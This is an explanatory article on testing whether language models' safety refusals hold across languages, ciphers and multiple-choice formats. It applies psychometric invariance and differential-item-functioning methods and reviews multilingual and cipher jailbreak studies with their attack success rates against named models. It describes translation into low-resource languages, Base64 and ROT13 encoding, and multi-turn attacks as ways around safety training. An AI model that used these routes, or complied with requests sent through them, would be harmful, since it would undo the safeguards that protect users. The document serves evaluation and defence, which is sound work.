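# Testing whether a language model's safety behavior stays the same across languages, ciphers and formats

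## What it means for a safety test to work the same way in every representation

Developers train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or a weapon. To test this training, evaluators send the model a list of harmful prompts, grade each reply as safe or unsafe, and report the unsafe-response rate, which is the share of prompts that got an unsafe reply. Many of these lists started out in English, but the same content can reach a model in other representations: another language or script, a cipher, or another format such as a multiple-choice question.

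Suppose an evaluator gives a model four versions of one request, for a way to break into a locked car, each in a fresh conversation. In English, the model refuses. In Swahili, it explains how to do it. In a cipher that swaps the letters around, it returns something garbled. When the request is a multiple-choice question with four methods, it picks the one that works. The developer's safety training may well have taken hold in English prose and not much further, but four replies aren't enough to rule out other explanations. The Swahili translation might have made the request milder, or the person grading the reply may read Swahili badly. The model may never have decoded the cipher. Picking an option is arguably not the same act as writing out instructions. On another try, the model might have answered the English version too. Education researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades,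 because they need to know whether a mathematics test is still the same test after it is translated for another country.

The problem arises for three behaviors, which are refusal, instruction following and resistance to prompt injection. Instruction following matters here because developers give many of their restrictions as instructions, and a model that follows its instructions in English may ignore some of them in another language. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. An evaluator can score all three behaviors as yes or no (the model refused, it followed the instruction, it stayed on the user's task), so the same theory covers them. Refusal is the running example below.

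### Measurement invariance and its levels

Psychological and educational tests aim at latent traits, properties that nobody observes directly and that researchers infer from responses. Mathematical ability is one. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests can be treated as another. The standard definition of a test that works alike for everyone comes from the psychologist William Meredith, who credited it to earlier work by Mellenbergh. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, called a score measurement invariant when

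F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

for every combination of values that can occur. Here x is the observed score, w the level of the trait, v the group that the test-taker belongs to, and F the probability distribution of the score. Wu, Li and Zumbo (2007), in *Decoding the Meaning of Factorial Invariance*, put it in plainer terms: once a person's true level is known, learning the person's group does not change the probability of any score. For a single harmful prompt with a yes-or-no outcome, the condition is that two test-takers with the same tendency to refuse have the same probability of refusing that prompt, whether it reaches them in English or in Swahili.

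Under this definition, groups can still differ in the trait itself. A class that has learned less algebra will do worse on a perfectly invariant algebra test, as it should. So a lower refusal rate in Swahili does not by itself show that the test has stopped working. Invariance across broad groups also does not guarantee invariance across finer ones. Meredith pointed out that a test that is invariant between the sexes may not be once each sex is split into age groups. Similarly, a refusal test could be invariant between English and a pooled set of low-resource languages (languages with little text in models' training data) but not between English and Javanese alone.

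Researchers usually test invariance in steps, by writing each response as a small regression:

response = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The loading is how much the response rises when the trait rises by one unit, and the intercept is the expected response when the trait is zero. Wu and colleagues set out four levels, each adding a requirement to the one before.

Configural invariance requires only that every group have the same number of traits, with the same items depending on each. If a single tendency explains a model's refusals of fraud, weapons and hate speech prompts in English, a single tendency must also explain them in Swahili. A cipher could easily violate this requirement, because refusals may then also depend on a second trait, how well the model decodes the cipher.

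Weak invariance adds equal loadings, so a model that is one unit safer than another scores higher by the same amount on a given prompt in Swahili as in English. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains that equal loadings let survey researchers compare relationships across groups. An evaluator could similarly test whether refusal rises equally steeply with some other property of the models in both languages. Comparing average refusal requires strong invariance, which adds equal intercepts, so a model with the same trait level in both languages has the same expected refusal of a given prompt in both. Strict invariance also requires equal noise. In the usual models for yes-or-no responses, the probability already determines the noise, so the first three levels matter most for refusals.

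Researchers often check less than the theory requires. Wu and colleagues cite a review of applied psychology in which 99 percent of the studies had checked loadings but only 12 percent had checked intercepts. Intercepts matter for safety tests because the comparison most people want to make, between refusal rates in different languages, depends on them.

### The two-parameter formula

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that predict each single response from the test-taker's trait and the properties of the item. An item is one test prompt, and it counts as the same item in all its representations. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, applied IRT to refusals, with language models in the role of test-takers. The two-parameter version is

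P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b))

P(safe) is the probability that the model responds safely to the item. θ (theta) is the model's safety, the latent trait. The item's difficulty is b, where "difficult" means hard to refuse. A model whose θ equals b gives a safe response half the time. The item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply the probability rises as θ passes b, and therefore how well the item separates safer models from less safe ones. If a is near zero, the item barely separates them. The function σ (sigma) is the logistic curve, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability.

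The formula connects to the levels of invariance because a(θ − b) expands to aθ − ab, where a acts as the loading and −ab as the intercept. An item with the same a and b in two languages therefore has equal loadings and intercepts. *Measuring Cross-Cultural Supernatural Beliefs with Self- and Peer-Reports* similarly treats equal intercepts as equal item difficulties.

Two relatives of the formula matter in practice. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, fitted both of them, together with the two-parameter version, to tests of ability. The one-parameter model drops a and treats every item as equally sharp. The three-parameter model adds a floor c for lucky guesses:

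P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

The floor matters in a multiple-choice test, where a model that picks at random among four options, only one of them safe, will look safe a quarter of the time. It matters little when a model writes its own reply.

### An overall shift and an item-specific shift

Suppose a prompt has a = 1 and b = 0, and a model has θ = 2. In English, the probability of a safe response is σ(2), or 0.88. If Swahili makes every prompt in the test harder to refuse by 0.5, the probability for this prompt falls to σ(1.5), or 0.82. If this prompt alone becomes harder by another 1, the probability falls to σ(0.5), or 0.62.

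| Condition | θ − b | P(safe) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| Swahili, overall shift of 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Swahili, overall shift plus item-specific shift of 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The drop from 0.88 to 0.82 is the overall effect of the language, while the further drop from 0.82 to 0.62 is specific to this prompt in that language. The second drop is an example of differential item functioning (DIF), which means that one item behaves differently between conditions even after matching test-takers on the trait and accounting for the overall difference. Reporting only the raw drop of 26 points would mix the two effects.

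Raw percentages also mislead because the logistic curve is steeper in the middle than near its ends, so the same shift changes some refusal rates more than others. Suppose a second prompt has b = 2, so the same model refuses it half the time in English. The overall shift of 0.5 alone lowers that rate to σ(−0.5), or 0.38. This is a loss of 12 points, compared with 6 for the first prompt, though neither prompt has any DIF at this stage. Psychometricians therefore measure shifts in logits, the logarithm of the odds P/(1 − P), because both prompts move by exactly 0.5 on that scale.

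Item-specific shifts of this size do occur. Dhar and colleagues looked for them in two translated ability tests, using about a hundred models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. On grade-school mathematics problems in ten languages, 48 percent of the items they tested showed significant DIF relative to English, with an average shift of 1.14 logits. On a broad knowledge test in six languages, 32 percent did, with an average shift of 1.50 logits. These tests measured correct answers, and refusals may behave differently. Still, if translation affects a third to a half of ordinary exam questions, it would be rash to assume that it doesn't affect harmful prompts.

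In the Swahili example, the extra shift of 1 is the same for safe and unsafe models. Psychometricians call this uniform DIF, where the item's b changes but its a does not. In non-uniform DIF, a changes, and the size or even the direction of the effect depends on the test-taker. Suppose a prompt has b = 0 in both languages, but a falls from 1 in English to 0.5 in Swahili. For a fairly safe model with θ = 2, the probability of a safe response falls from 0.88 to 0.73. For an unsafe model with θ = −2, it rises from 0.12 to 0.27, so the model looks safer in Swahili than in English. The average over many models could show no gap, even though the prompt has become a much poorer guide to which models are safe.

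### Three detectors

The simplest of the three methods in common use, the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, needs little more than counting. It combines several two-by-two tables into one measure of association. Paul Holland and Dorothy Thayer of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organization, applied this existing technique to test items in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (1986). The idea is to compare test-takers only with others at the same overall level, or to "compare the comparable", as Dorans and Holland (1992) put it in *DIF Detection and Description*.

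As an example with invented counts, suppose an evaluator runs a whole safety test on 60 models, once in English and once in Swahili. The evaluator sorts the 120 runs into three bands by how many prompts the model refused, then counts how often the models in each band refused the one harmful prompt being studied.

| Overall refusal in the sitting | English: refused | English: answered | Swahili: refused | Swahili: answered |
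|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Middle | 12 | 8 | 7 | 13 |
| High | 26 | 4 | 7 | 3 |

More of the Swahili sittings fall in the low band, because in this example the models refuse less in Swahili across the board. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio multiplies English refusals by Swahili answers in each band, divides by the 40 sittings in the band and adds up the results. It then does the same with English answers and Swahili refusals, and divides the first sum by the second:

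(4×24/40 + 12×13/40 + 26×3/40) / (6×6/40 + 8×7/40 + 4×7/40) = 8.25 / 3.00 = 2.75

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. Here, among sittings with similar overall refusal, the odds of refusing this prompt are 2.75 times as high in English as in Swahili. The natural logarithm of 2.75 is 1.01, close to the item-specific shift of 1 in the earlier example. If the evaluator had pooled the sittings across bands, the odds of refusal would have been 42 to 18 in English and 20 to 40 in Swahili, a ratio of 4.67. The excess over 2.75 comes from the general drop in refusal rather than this prompt. The chi-square statistic, which measures how surprising the counts would be if the true ratio were 1, is about 4.4 for this table. That is slightly above the conventional threshold of 3.84, so the result is significant.

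The weakness of the method is non-uniform DIF. It combines the bands into one ratio, so an effect that favors English in the high band and Swahili in the low band can cancel out. *A comparison of logistic regression and Mantel-Haenszel procedures* (1993) gives this as the reason for the second detector, logistic regression, which Swaminathan and Rogers had introduced in 1990. Paek (2009), in *Three Statistical Testing Procedures in Logistic Regression*, sets it out as three nested models for the log-odds of a correct response. With refusal in place of correctness they are:

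M0: β0 + β1T

M1: β0 + β1T + β2G

M2: β0 + β1T + β2G + β3(T × G)

T is the total score in the sitting, and G is 0 for English and 1 for Swahili. If M1 predicts the responses significantly better than M0, language matters even at the same total score, and the item has uniform DIF. If M2 improves on M1, the effect of language changes with the total score, and the DIF is non-uniform. If a prompt's discrimination parameter, a, halves in Swahili, as in the crossing example, β3 would be nonzero, but β2 could be near zero.

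Paek simulated 41-item tests with groups of 100 to 500 people each and found that a statistical test aimed at one kind of DIF consistently outperformed a general comparison of M0 with M2. An evaluator who suspects a particular kind of DIF is therefore better off testing for that kind. Paek also shows that the Mantel-Haenszel statistic is almost identical to one standard way of comparing M0 with M1, so the two are nearly the same method for detecting uniform DIF.

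The third detector, Lord's chi-square, works with the IRT parameters themselves. The evaluator fits the two-parameter model separately in each language, puts both sets of estimates on a common scale, and asks whether an item's a and b differ by more than their margins of error allow. In symbols,

χ² = d′ (S_E + S_S)⁻¹ d

where d is the pair of differences in a and b, d′ is the same pair written as a row, and S_E and S_S are the matrices of estimation error in English and Swahili. Suppose that b is higher by 1.0 in Swahili with a standard error of 0.3 in each language, that a is lower by 0.2 with a standard error of 0.2 in each, and that the errors are uncorrelated. Then χ² is 1.0²/0.18 + 0.2²/0.08, or about 6.1, just over the threshold of 5.99 for two parameters. Because it covers a as well as b, the statistic picks up both kinds of DIF.

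The need for a common scale is easy to overlook. Zumbo (2007), in *Three Generations of DIF Analyses*, notes that the zero point of θ is arbitrary in any IRT model, and criticizes analysts who subtract one group's difficulties from another's without aligning the two scales. Alignment requires anchor items, which the evaluator assumes are unchanged. Zhang and colleagues used Lord's statistic to choose theirs. The other two detectors rest on a similar but less visible assumption, because they match on the total score. If half the items in that total have shifted, the matching has shifted too.

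### Where language models differ from human test-takers

In human testing, the two groups are different people. Zumbo observes that nearly all DIF studies are observational for this reason, which makes it hard to say what caused a difference. An evaluator can give the same language model the test in English, then in Swahili, then in cipher, and the model will have no memory of the earlier tests as long as each prompt opens a new conversation. Because the evaluator assigns the representation, the study is an experiment. If the model refuses more often in English over enough repetitions, the change of representation caused the difference, though the result doesn't show which part of the change was responsible.

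This advantage raises the question of whether θ belongs to the model or to the model in a given language. On the first view, a model has one θ wherever it is tested, so even the overall shift from 0.88 to 0.82 breaks Meredith's condition, because the same θ gives two probabilities. On the second view, the model is less safe in Swahili, where its θ is 1.5, and the test has measured this correctly. The data cannot distinguish the two views, because lowering θ by 0.5 has the same effect as raising b by 0.5, so σ(a((θ − 0.5) − b)) = σ(a(θ − (b + 0.5))). Dhar and colleagues raise this problem when they remark that matching groups on ability is ill-defined if language affects models' overall performance. The choice hardly matters to someone deciding whether to release a model in Kenya, since the probability for users there is 0.82 on either view. It does matter for the terminology, and the definition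 of DIF avoids the question by setting aside the overall difference before examining single items.

Models may not have stable traits at all. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) warn that models' sensitivity to prompt wording and sampling settings strains the assumption of trait stability. The warning is especially relevant here because the whole experiment consists of changing the prompt's form. The framework is still useful, because an evaluator who checks for configural invariance will find that it fails if refusals in cipher bear no orderly relation to refusals in English.

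Statistical power is a more practical worry. Exam boards have thousands of test-takers, while Dhar and colleagues had about a hundred models and Zhang and colleagues had 61 configurations. Many of those configurations were the same model at different sampling settings, so there were even fewer separate test-takers. The standard formulas also assume that the two groups contain different people, but in the Mantel-Haenszel example both groups contain the same 60 models, so the threshold of 3.84 is only approximate. Federiakin (2025) adds in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that someone tuning a single model cannot fit such statistics. That person can still run each prompt many times in each language, convert the refusal rates to logits, and look for prompts whose shift is far from the average.

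The largest difference is in what an evaluator should do with an item that a detector has flagged. An exam board normally treats DIF as a defect and rewrites or drops the question. Dhar and colleagues similarly recommend re-translating or removing flagged items in translated ability tests. Doing this in a safety test could be harmful. Suppose a model refuses a weapons prompt in English but answers a faithful Swahili translation, while refusing most other Swahili prompts. The prompt has severe DIF, and it is also the most important result in the data. If the evaluator deletes it, the test becomes more nearly invariant, but the results no longer show this safety failure.

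Zumbo distinguishes two kinds of DIF in human testing. Item impact is DIF that comes from a true difference in the ability being measured, and item bias is DIF that comes from a feature of the item unrelated to that ability. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) apply Meredith's definition to language models that take human personality tests and draw a similar distinction. When invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the thing it measures differs between the two groups. No detector can distinguish these cases, so all three would give the same output for a real gap in the model's safety and for a botched translation.

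### Rival explanations of a gap

Federiakin describes test development as eliminating alternative explanations. Before saying that one student knows less science than another, a tester has to show that the scores reflect knowledge of science and not some other ability, and that the difference isn't due to chance or irrelevant factors. A gap in refusal between two representations has at least five possible explanations, and more than one can apply to the same gap.

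Weaker safety is the explanation the test is meant to find. The model understands the Swahili request, the request is as harmful as the English one, and the model helps anyway. This can happen on all subjects, which produces an overall shift, or only on particular subjects, which produces DIF.

Failure to understand a request can make a model look either less safe or safer than it is. A model that misses the harmful part of a request may answer the rest. A model that cannot read a cipher at all produces nonsense, and if the grading rule counts nonsense as safe, the least capable model will get the best safety score. Tests for humans have a similar problem, as in Zumbo's example of a mathematics test made of word problems, which also measures reading. To rule this out, an evaluator needs a comprehension check that tests whether the model understood the content, separately from whether it refused.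 It also helps to include a benign prompt in the same representation. A model that refuses the harmful prompt and answers the benign one has at least told them apart, but if it refuses or garbles both, the evaluator has learned nothing about its safety.

Altered meaning is a fault in the item. A translator may pick a softer word for a drug or drop the phrase that made the request dangerous, so the two versions are no longer the same item. Because these slips affect single prompts, they look exactly like DIF. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to check suspicious prompts and traced some of the most extreme shifts to severe mistranslations. Ciphers almost never have this problem, since anyone with the key can recover the original text letter for letter. Multiple-choice versions are much more prone to it because they replace a request for a written answer with a choice among ready-made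 ones. An evaluator then has to argue that choosing a letter does comparable harm.

Judge error arises after the model has replied, when the judge, the person or model that labels each response, labels one incorrectly. If the judge wrongly marks a tenth of the safe Swahili replies as unsafe, a true unsafe-response rate of 12 percent will appear to be 21 percent.

The last possible explanation is chance, because a model usually draws its replies at random. If the probability of refusal is 0.88 in both English and Swahili, and the evaluator collects one reply in each language, only one of the two will be a refusal about 21 percent of the time. The evaluator with the locked car could easily have seen a difference where none existed. Even 100 prompts may be too few. If each is put once in each language and the true refusal rate falls from 88 to 82 percent, the measured difference has a standard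 error of about 5 points, so the fall is barely distinguishable from no change. With 1,000 replies in each language, the standard error is about 1.6 points, and the same fall is easy to detect.

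## Harmful requests translated into other languages: MultiJail and later tests

In October 2023, three research groups published tests of whether safety training carries over from English to other languages. All three translated harmful prompts, counted the unsafe replies, and found more in other languages than in English. The models they tested are now old, but later work uses their results as the baseline.

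### The 2023 studies

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, built a dataset called MultiJail from 315 harmful English prompts, 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a collection of attacks on Anthropic's models. Native speakers translated the prompts into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample. The researchers grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use for training. Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese each have more than 1 percent and count as high-resource. Arabic, Korean and Thai have between 0.1 and 1 percent, and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese have less than 0.1 percent. The researchers machine-translated each reply into English, and GPT-4 labeled it safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or incoherent).

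| Unsafe-response rate (percent) | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.63 | 4.34 | 11.32 | 14.92 |
| GPT-4 | 0.95 | 3.60 | 4.13 | 10.16 |

Unsafe answers were about three times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, much of this gap comes from Bengali, where 28.25 percent of answers were unsafe. The other low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, averaged only about 8.3 percent, which is below the medium-resource average. GPT-4's gap depends less on Bengali, since its low-resource average is still 8.9 percent without it.

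Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, reported a much larger effect. They used Google Translate to translate the 520 instructions of AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, into 12 languages, then translated GPT-4's replies back into English and labeled them by hand. GPT-4 answered 79 percent of the prompts in at least one of four low-resource languages, which is the paper's best-known figure. The average for each of those languages alone was 35 percent. The 79 percent figure is relevant to an attacker who can try all four languages, but it shouldn't be compared with the result of a single attempt in English.

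The two studies roughly agree where they overlap. GPT-4's unsafe-response rate in Bengali was 13.3 percent on AdvBench and 12.7 percent on MultiJail. The larger effect that Yong and colleagues found seems to come mostly from their choice of languages, which included some with very little text online.

| Language | Answered (%) | Refused (%) | Unclear (%) | Refusals as a share of clear replies (%) |
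|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 99 |
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 | 24 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 | 51 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 | 14 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 | 53 |

GPT-4 gave fewer unsafe answers in Hmong than in Zulu, but that doesn't show it was safer in Hmong, because two-thirds of its Hmong replies were unclear and it refused fewer than 5 percent of the Hmong prompts. In unclear replies, GPT-4 often produced nonsense, named the language and translated the prompt, or misread the request, for instance by taking a computer script for a theater script. Among the clear replies, refusal was rarest in Hmong. The last column puts the languages in a different order, but it is only a rough guide because the prompts that got clear replies may not be typical of the rest.

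Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, assembled XSafety, which has 2,800 prompts in each of ten widely spoken languages. Thirteen of its 14 categories come from a Chinese test, so most of the English prompts are themselves translations. Google Translate produced the drafts, and professional translators proofread them twice, changing 15.5 percent in the first round and 3.4 percent in the second. ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 1.0 percent of the English prompts and to an average of 15.9 percent in the other languages, with a high of 37.4 percent in Bengali. Three other models also did worse outside English:

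- Google's PaLM 2 went from 10.3 to 18.7 percent.
- Meta's Llama 2 went from 14.6 to 23.6 percent.
- Vicuna, an open model, went from 6.0 to 33.4 percent.

ChatGPT's rate was 14.7 percent even in German, a language with plenty of training text. XSafety's prompts include insults and offensive opinions as well as requests for help with crimes, so a model can fail by agreeing with a prompt, which makes XSafety's rates hard to compare with MultiJail's. Wang and colleagues also let the translators adjust prompts to suit each culture, so some prompts may differ between languages in more than wording.

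Two experiments suggest that weak safety training caused many of these failures. Wang and colleagues told ChatGPT to think in English before replying in the user's language, which cut unsafe replies outside English by 42 percent. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 500 example exchanges in ten languages, and its average rate of unsafe replies outside English fell from 10.19 to 3.95 percent. Five hundred examples are too few to teach a model much Bengali or Javanese, so the model probably already understood many of the requests but had not learned to refuse them. Only studies of its internal activations could test that directly.

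### Retests on newer models

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, on MultiJail prompts. They used Google Translate to translate the prompts into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, and kept only the 47 that best survived translation into the language and back. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave unsafe responses more than 10 percent of the time, with rates of 17.4 percent in Zulu and 13.0 percent in Swahili. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation alone no longer gets harmful prompts past the safety training of current models.

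Their data don't show that the gap between English and other languages has closed. Every model had its lowest rate in English, and although the effect of language wasn't significant (p = 0.089), 47 prompts are too few to detect a gap of a few points. They also overstate the improvement by comparing their results with a Swahili rate of 83.49 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. The MultiJail averages imply that its rate for plain Swahili prompts was at most 16.5 percent. The higher figure presumably comes from a separate experiment in which Deng and colleagues added a jailbreak prompt, text written to get around safety training, to every request.

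*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger test, found more mixed results when it compared 16 models in English and African languages. On average, refusals fell from 78.1 percent in English to 62.7 percent in six African languages, but unsafe answers rose only from 15.8 to 17.2 percent. Most of the lost refusals became off-target replies, which rose from 6.1 to 20.1 percent. Some individual results were much worse than the average. On directly translated prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 2 percent in English, 47 percent in Chichewa and 58 percent in Yoruba. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 7 percent or below in all but one language. So plain translation still works well against some models newer than those Marx and Dunaiski tested. These figures are approximate, because the judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with native speakers on only 65 percent of a sample of replies.

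### How a poor translation can look like a safe model

Suppose a model would give unsafe answers to 40 percent of harmful prompts in Zulu if they were translated correctly. If the translation garbles 30 percent of the prompts, and the model gives irrelevant replies to those, the measured rate falls to 28 percent. The model looks safer only because the translation was bad. Error rates this high are realistic. In *LinguaSafe*, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) checked harmful prompts that a language model had translated and found errors in 71 percent of a Bengali sample and 36 percent of a Malay one.

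Marx and Dunaiski argue that this happened in their second experiment, in which an attacker spread a harmful request over several messages. They took 55 such multi-turn conversations that had already worked on other models and sent them to the models message by message. In English, the unsafe-response rate ranged from 52.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 83.6 percent for GPT-4o mini, far higher than with single prompts. In Xhosa and Zulu, rates were much lower, between 21.8 and 58.2 percent, but the models also gave more irrelevant or garbled replies. Marx and Dunaiski then asked native speakers to correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves.

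| Language | Prewritten messages (%) | Human testers (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | 88.1 | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | 89.4 | +20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3 | 63.3 | +1.0 |
| Zulu | 49.1 | 61.7 | +12.7 |
| Xhosa | 45.7 | 58.0 | +12.3 |

Marx and Dunaiski report human gains of 28.6 percent for Xhosa and 30.6 percent for Zulu in their conclusion. Those figures don't match their results, which show gains of 12.3 and 12.7 points, or about 27 and 26 percent in relative terms.

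They attribute the gains to better translation, but the success rate in English, which needed no translation, also rose by 15.3 points. The human testers could change their approach after each reply, which probably explains much of the improvement in every language. Individual skill also mattered, since success rates among the three Zulu speakers ranged from 29 to 79 percent. Isolating the effect of translation quality requires sending the same fixed prompts in both human and machine translation. Deng and colleagues did this with MultiJail and found slightly more unsafe answers with machine translation (11.15 percent against 10.19), a difference that could be chance. The garbled replies are therefore stronger evidence than the human testers' gains that poor translation hid unsafe behavior.

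### Translated, adapted and native prompts

A perfectly translated prompt can still be an odd test, such as a question in Hausa about an American tax form. Evaluators can instead adapt prompts to the local culture or write new ones for each country, but the further the prompts move from direct translation, the harder it is to compare results across languages.

Translation allows the closest comparison between languages because each prompt has a counterpart in every language. In *LLMs Lost in Translation*, Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) used translation to build M-ALERT, a set of about 15,000 prompts each in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They translated each prompt with several systems and kept the version with the highest automatic quality score. Models were sometimes less safe in English than in another language. On propaganda requests, Llama 3.1 gave safe replies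 55 percent of the time in English and 97 percent in German.

The matched prompts also show differences that averages hide. The model QwQ-32B was 97 to 98 percent safe in every language, but it got the same safety label in all five languages on only 89.4 percent of the prompts. Multiplying its five safety rates gives the same figure, as expected if its unsafe answers in each language fell on unrelated prompts. An evaluator who fixed the prompts that failed in English would therefore have missed most of those that failed in German. Some of this mismatch is chance, because Friedrich and colleagues sampled the replies at random.

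Ning and colleagues mixed all three kinds of prompt in LinguaSafe, which has 45,000 entries in 12 languages. To adapt English prompts, they had a language model translate them, check them for cultural fit and revise the weak ones, and then had people review the results. This process cut the error rate from 71 to 12 percent in Bengali and from 36 to 3 percent in Malay. The native prompts came from forums, social media and other online sources. They are more realistic but make the scores harder to interpret. GPT-4o's vulnerability score, which combines unsafe replies with a multiple-choice test of recognizing harm, was 15.6 in English, 24.5 in Bengali and 30.5 in Hungarian. Hungarian has far more text online than Bengali, so either GPT-4o has a specific weakness in Hungarian or the Hungarian prompts are harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did worst in Hungarian, which is consistent with the prompts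 being harder, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better in Hungarian than its average.

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has separate prompts for each of ten countries. A language model searched the web for local harms and drafted requests in the local language, and two native speakers per country chose among them. Translating an English list would not have produced one of the Korean topics, fraud involving *jeonse*, a lump-sum housing deposit. Another model then disguised the requests until they got past test models. Across ten leading models, the average success rate of these attacks was 34.5 percent for the United States, 52.8 percent for South Korea and 57.0 percent for the United Arab Emirates. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the language from that of the country. The disguises may also have been better for some countries. Half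 of the topics are the same everywhere, but the prompts are not, so the test has no anchor items.

Even with native prompts, a low attack success rate can mean that the model didn't understand the request. Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models from the countries concerned, and several with low attack success rates mostly gave irrelevant or incoherent replies. Attacks on the French model CroissantLLM succeeded only 8.0 percent of the time, but the model scored near chance on a general knowledge test.

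The trade-off is easier to see in TukaBench because Akinode and colleagues tested the same models with three kinds of prompt, each with an English version. The table gives unsafe-response rates in English, then the average over seven African languages.

| Model | Translated (%) | Adapted (%) | Locally written (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0 / 2.9 | 7.0 / 11.4 | 9.3 / 12.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.0 / 32.1 | 17.0 / 37.7 | 22.7 / 29.7 |
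| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0 / 4.4 | 11.0 / 7.9 | 19.8 / 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0 / 19.3 | 12.0 / 20.3 | 22.2 / 19.8 |

Akinode and colleagues conclude that cultural grounding makes models more vulnerable. Rates of unsafe answers do rise from translated to adapted prompts, but they rise in English too, often by more, so the adaptation must have changed what the prompts ask for as well as where they are set. Without the English versions, an evaluator might have blamed the whole increase on African languages. Claude Opus 4.8 gives more unsafe answers in African languages than in English on translated prompts, but fewer on adapted and locally written ones. Part of the reason may be that data collectors in Nigeria wrote the local prompts in English and the researchers dropped those that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which would tend to raise the English rates.

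Locally written prompts can therefore still be compared across languages if someone also translates them into English. Crowd-sourced collections usually lack these translations. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* describes a collection that the mobile industry association GSMA and the data-science platform Zindi drew from more than 42,000 attempts by 320 participants. Swahili accounts for a third of the tests and Akan for 3 percent. The collection is a good source of attacks that translators would not think of, but a higher success rate in Akan than in Swahili might only mean that the Akan volunteers were more skilled.

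### How little 14 prompts can show

Writing good prompts in a low-resource language is slow, so some test sets are very small. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with 14 harmful prompts in English and four West African languages (Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala). The model refused about 90 percent of the prompts in English and 35 to 55 percent in the West African languages, with the lowest rate in Igala.

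With 14 prompts, each one changes the refusal rate by about 7 percentage points. If the model answered each prompt once, a rate near 35 percent means 5 refusals, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 16 to 61 percent. A rate near 55 percent means 8 refusals, with an interval of about 33 to 79 percent. The ranking of the four languages is very unreliable because these intervals overlap so much.

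The gap with English is better supported, because each prompt is compared with its own English version. If the model refused 13 prompts in English and 5 in Igala, at least eight prompts lost their refusal. If losing and gaining a refusal were equally likely, eight changes in the same direction would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time. For the best of the four languages, with 8 refusals, the corresponding figure is about 6 percent, so it is uncertain whether that language has a gap at all. A lost refusal is also not necessarily a harmful answer, since the reply may be off-target, as some were in TukaBench. Running each prompt many times would measure more precisely how Gemini treats these 14 requests, but finding out how it treats harmful requests in Igala generally would require more prompts.

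## Harmful requests written in ciphers: CipherChat and later decryption tests

Ciphers avoid translation errors, but a model may not be able to read them. A test of encoded requests therefore has to distinguish refusals from failures to decode.

### Mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed the explanation that most later work starts from. Developers train a model on a wide variety of text, then teach it to refuse using a much narrower set of examples, so the model has abilities that its safety training never covered. It may therefore follow instructions in an unusual kind of input but fail to refuse harmful ones, which Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization. Their main example was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits.

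Researchers sent 32 harmful prompts to each of three models and sorted the replies by hand. They labeled a reply unclear if it was off-topic or showed that the model hadn't understood. ROT13 is a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another.

| Model and representation | Answered (%) | Refused (%) | Unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain English | 3 | 94 | 3 |
| GPT-4, Base64 | 34 | 66 | 0 |
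| GPT-4, ROT13 | 16 | 22 | 62 |
| Claude v1.3, plain English | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude v1.3, Base64 | 38 | 56 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, plain English | 3 | 97 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Base64 | 3 | 6 | 91 |

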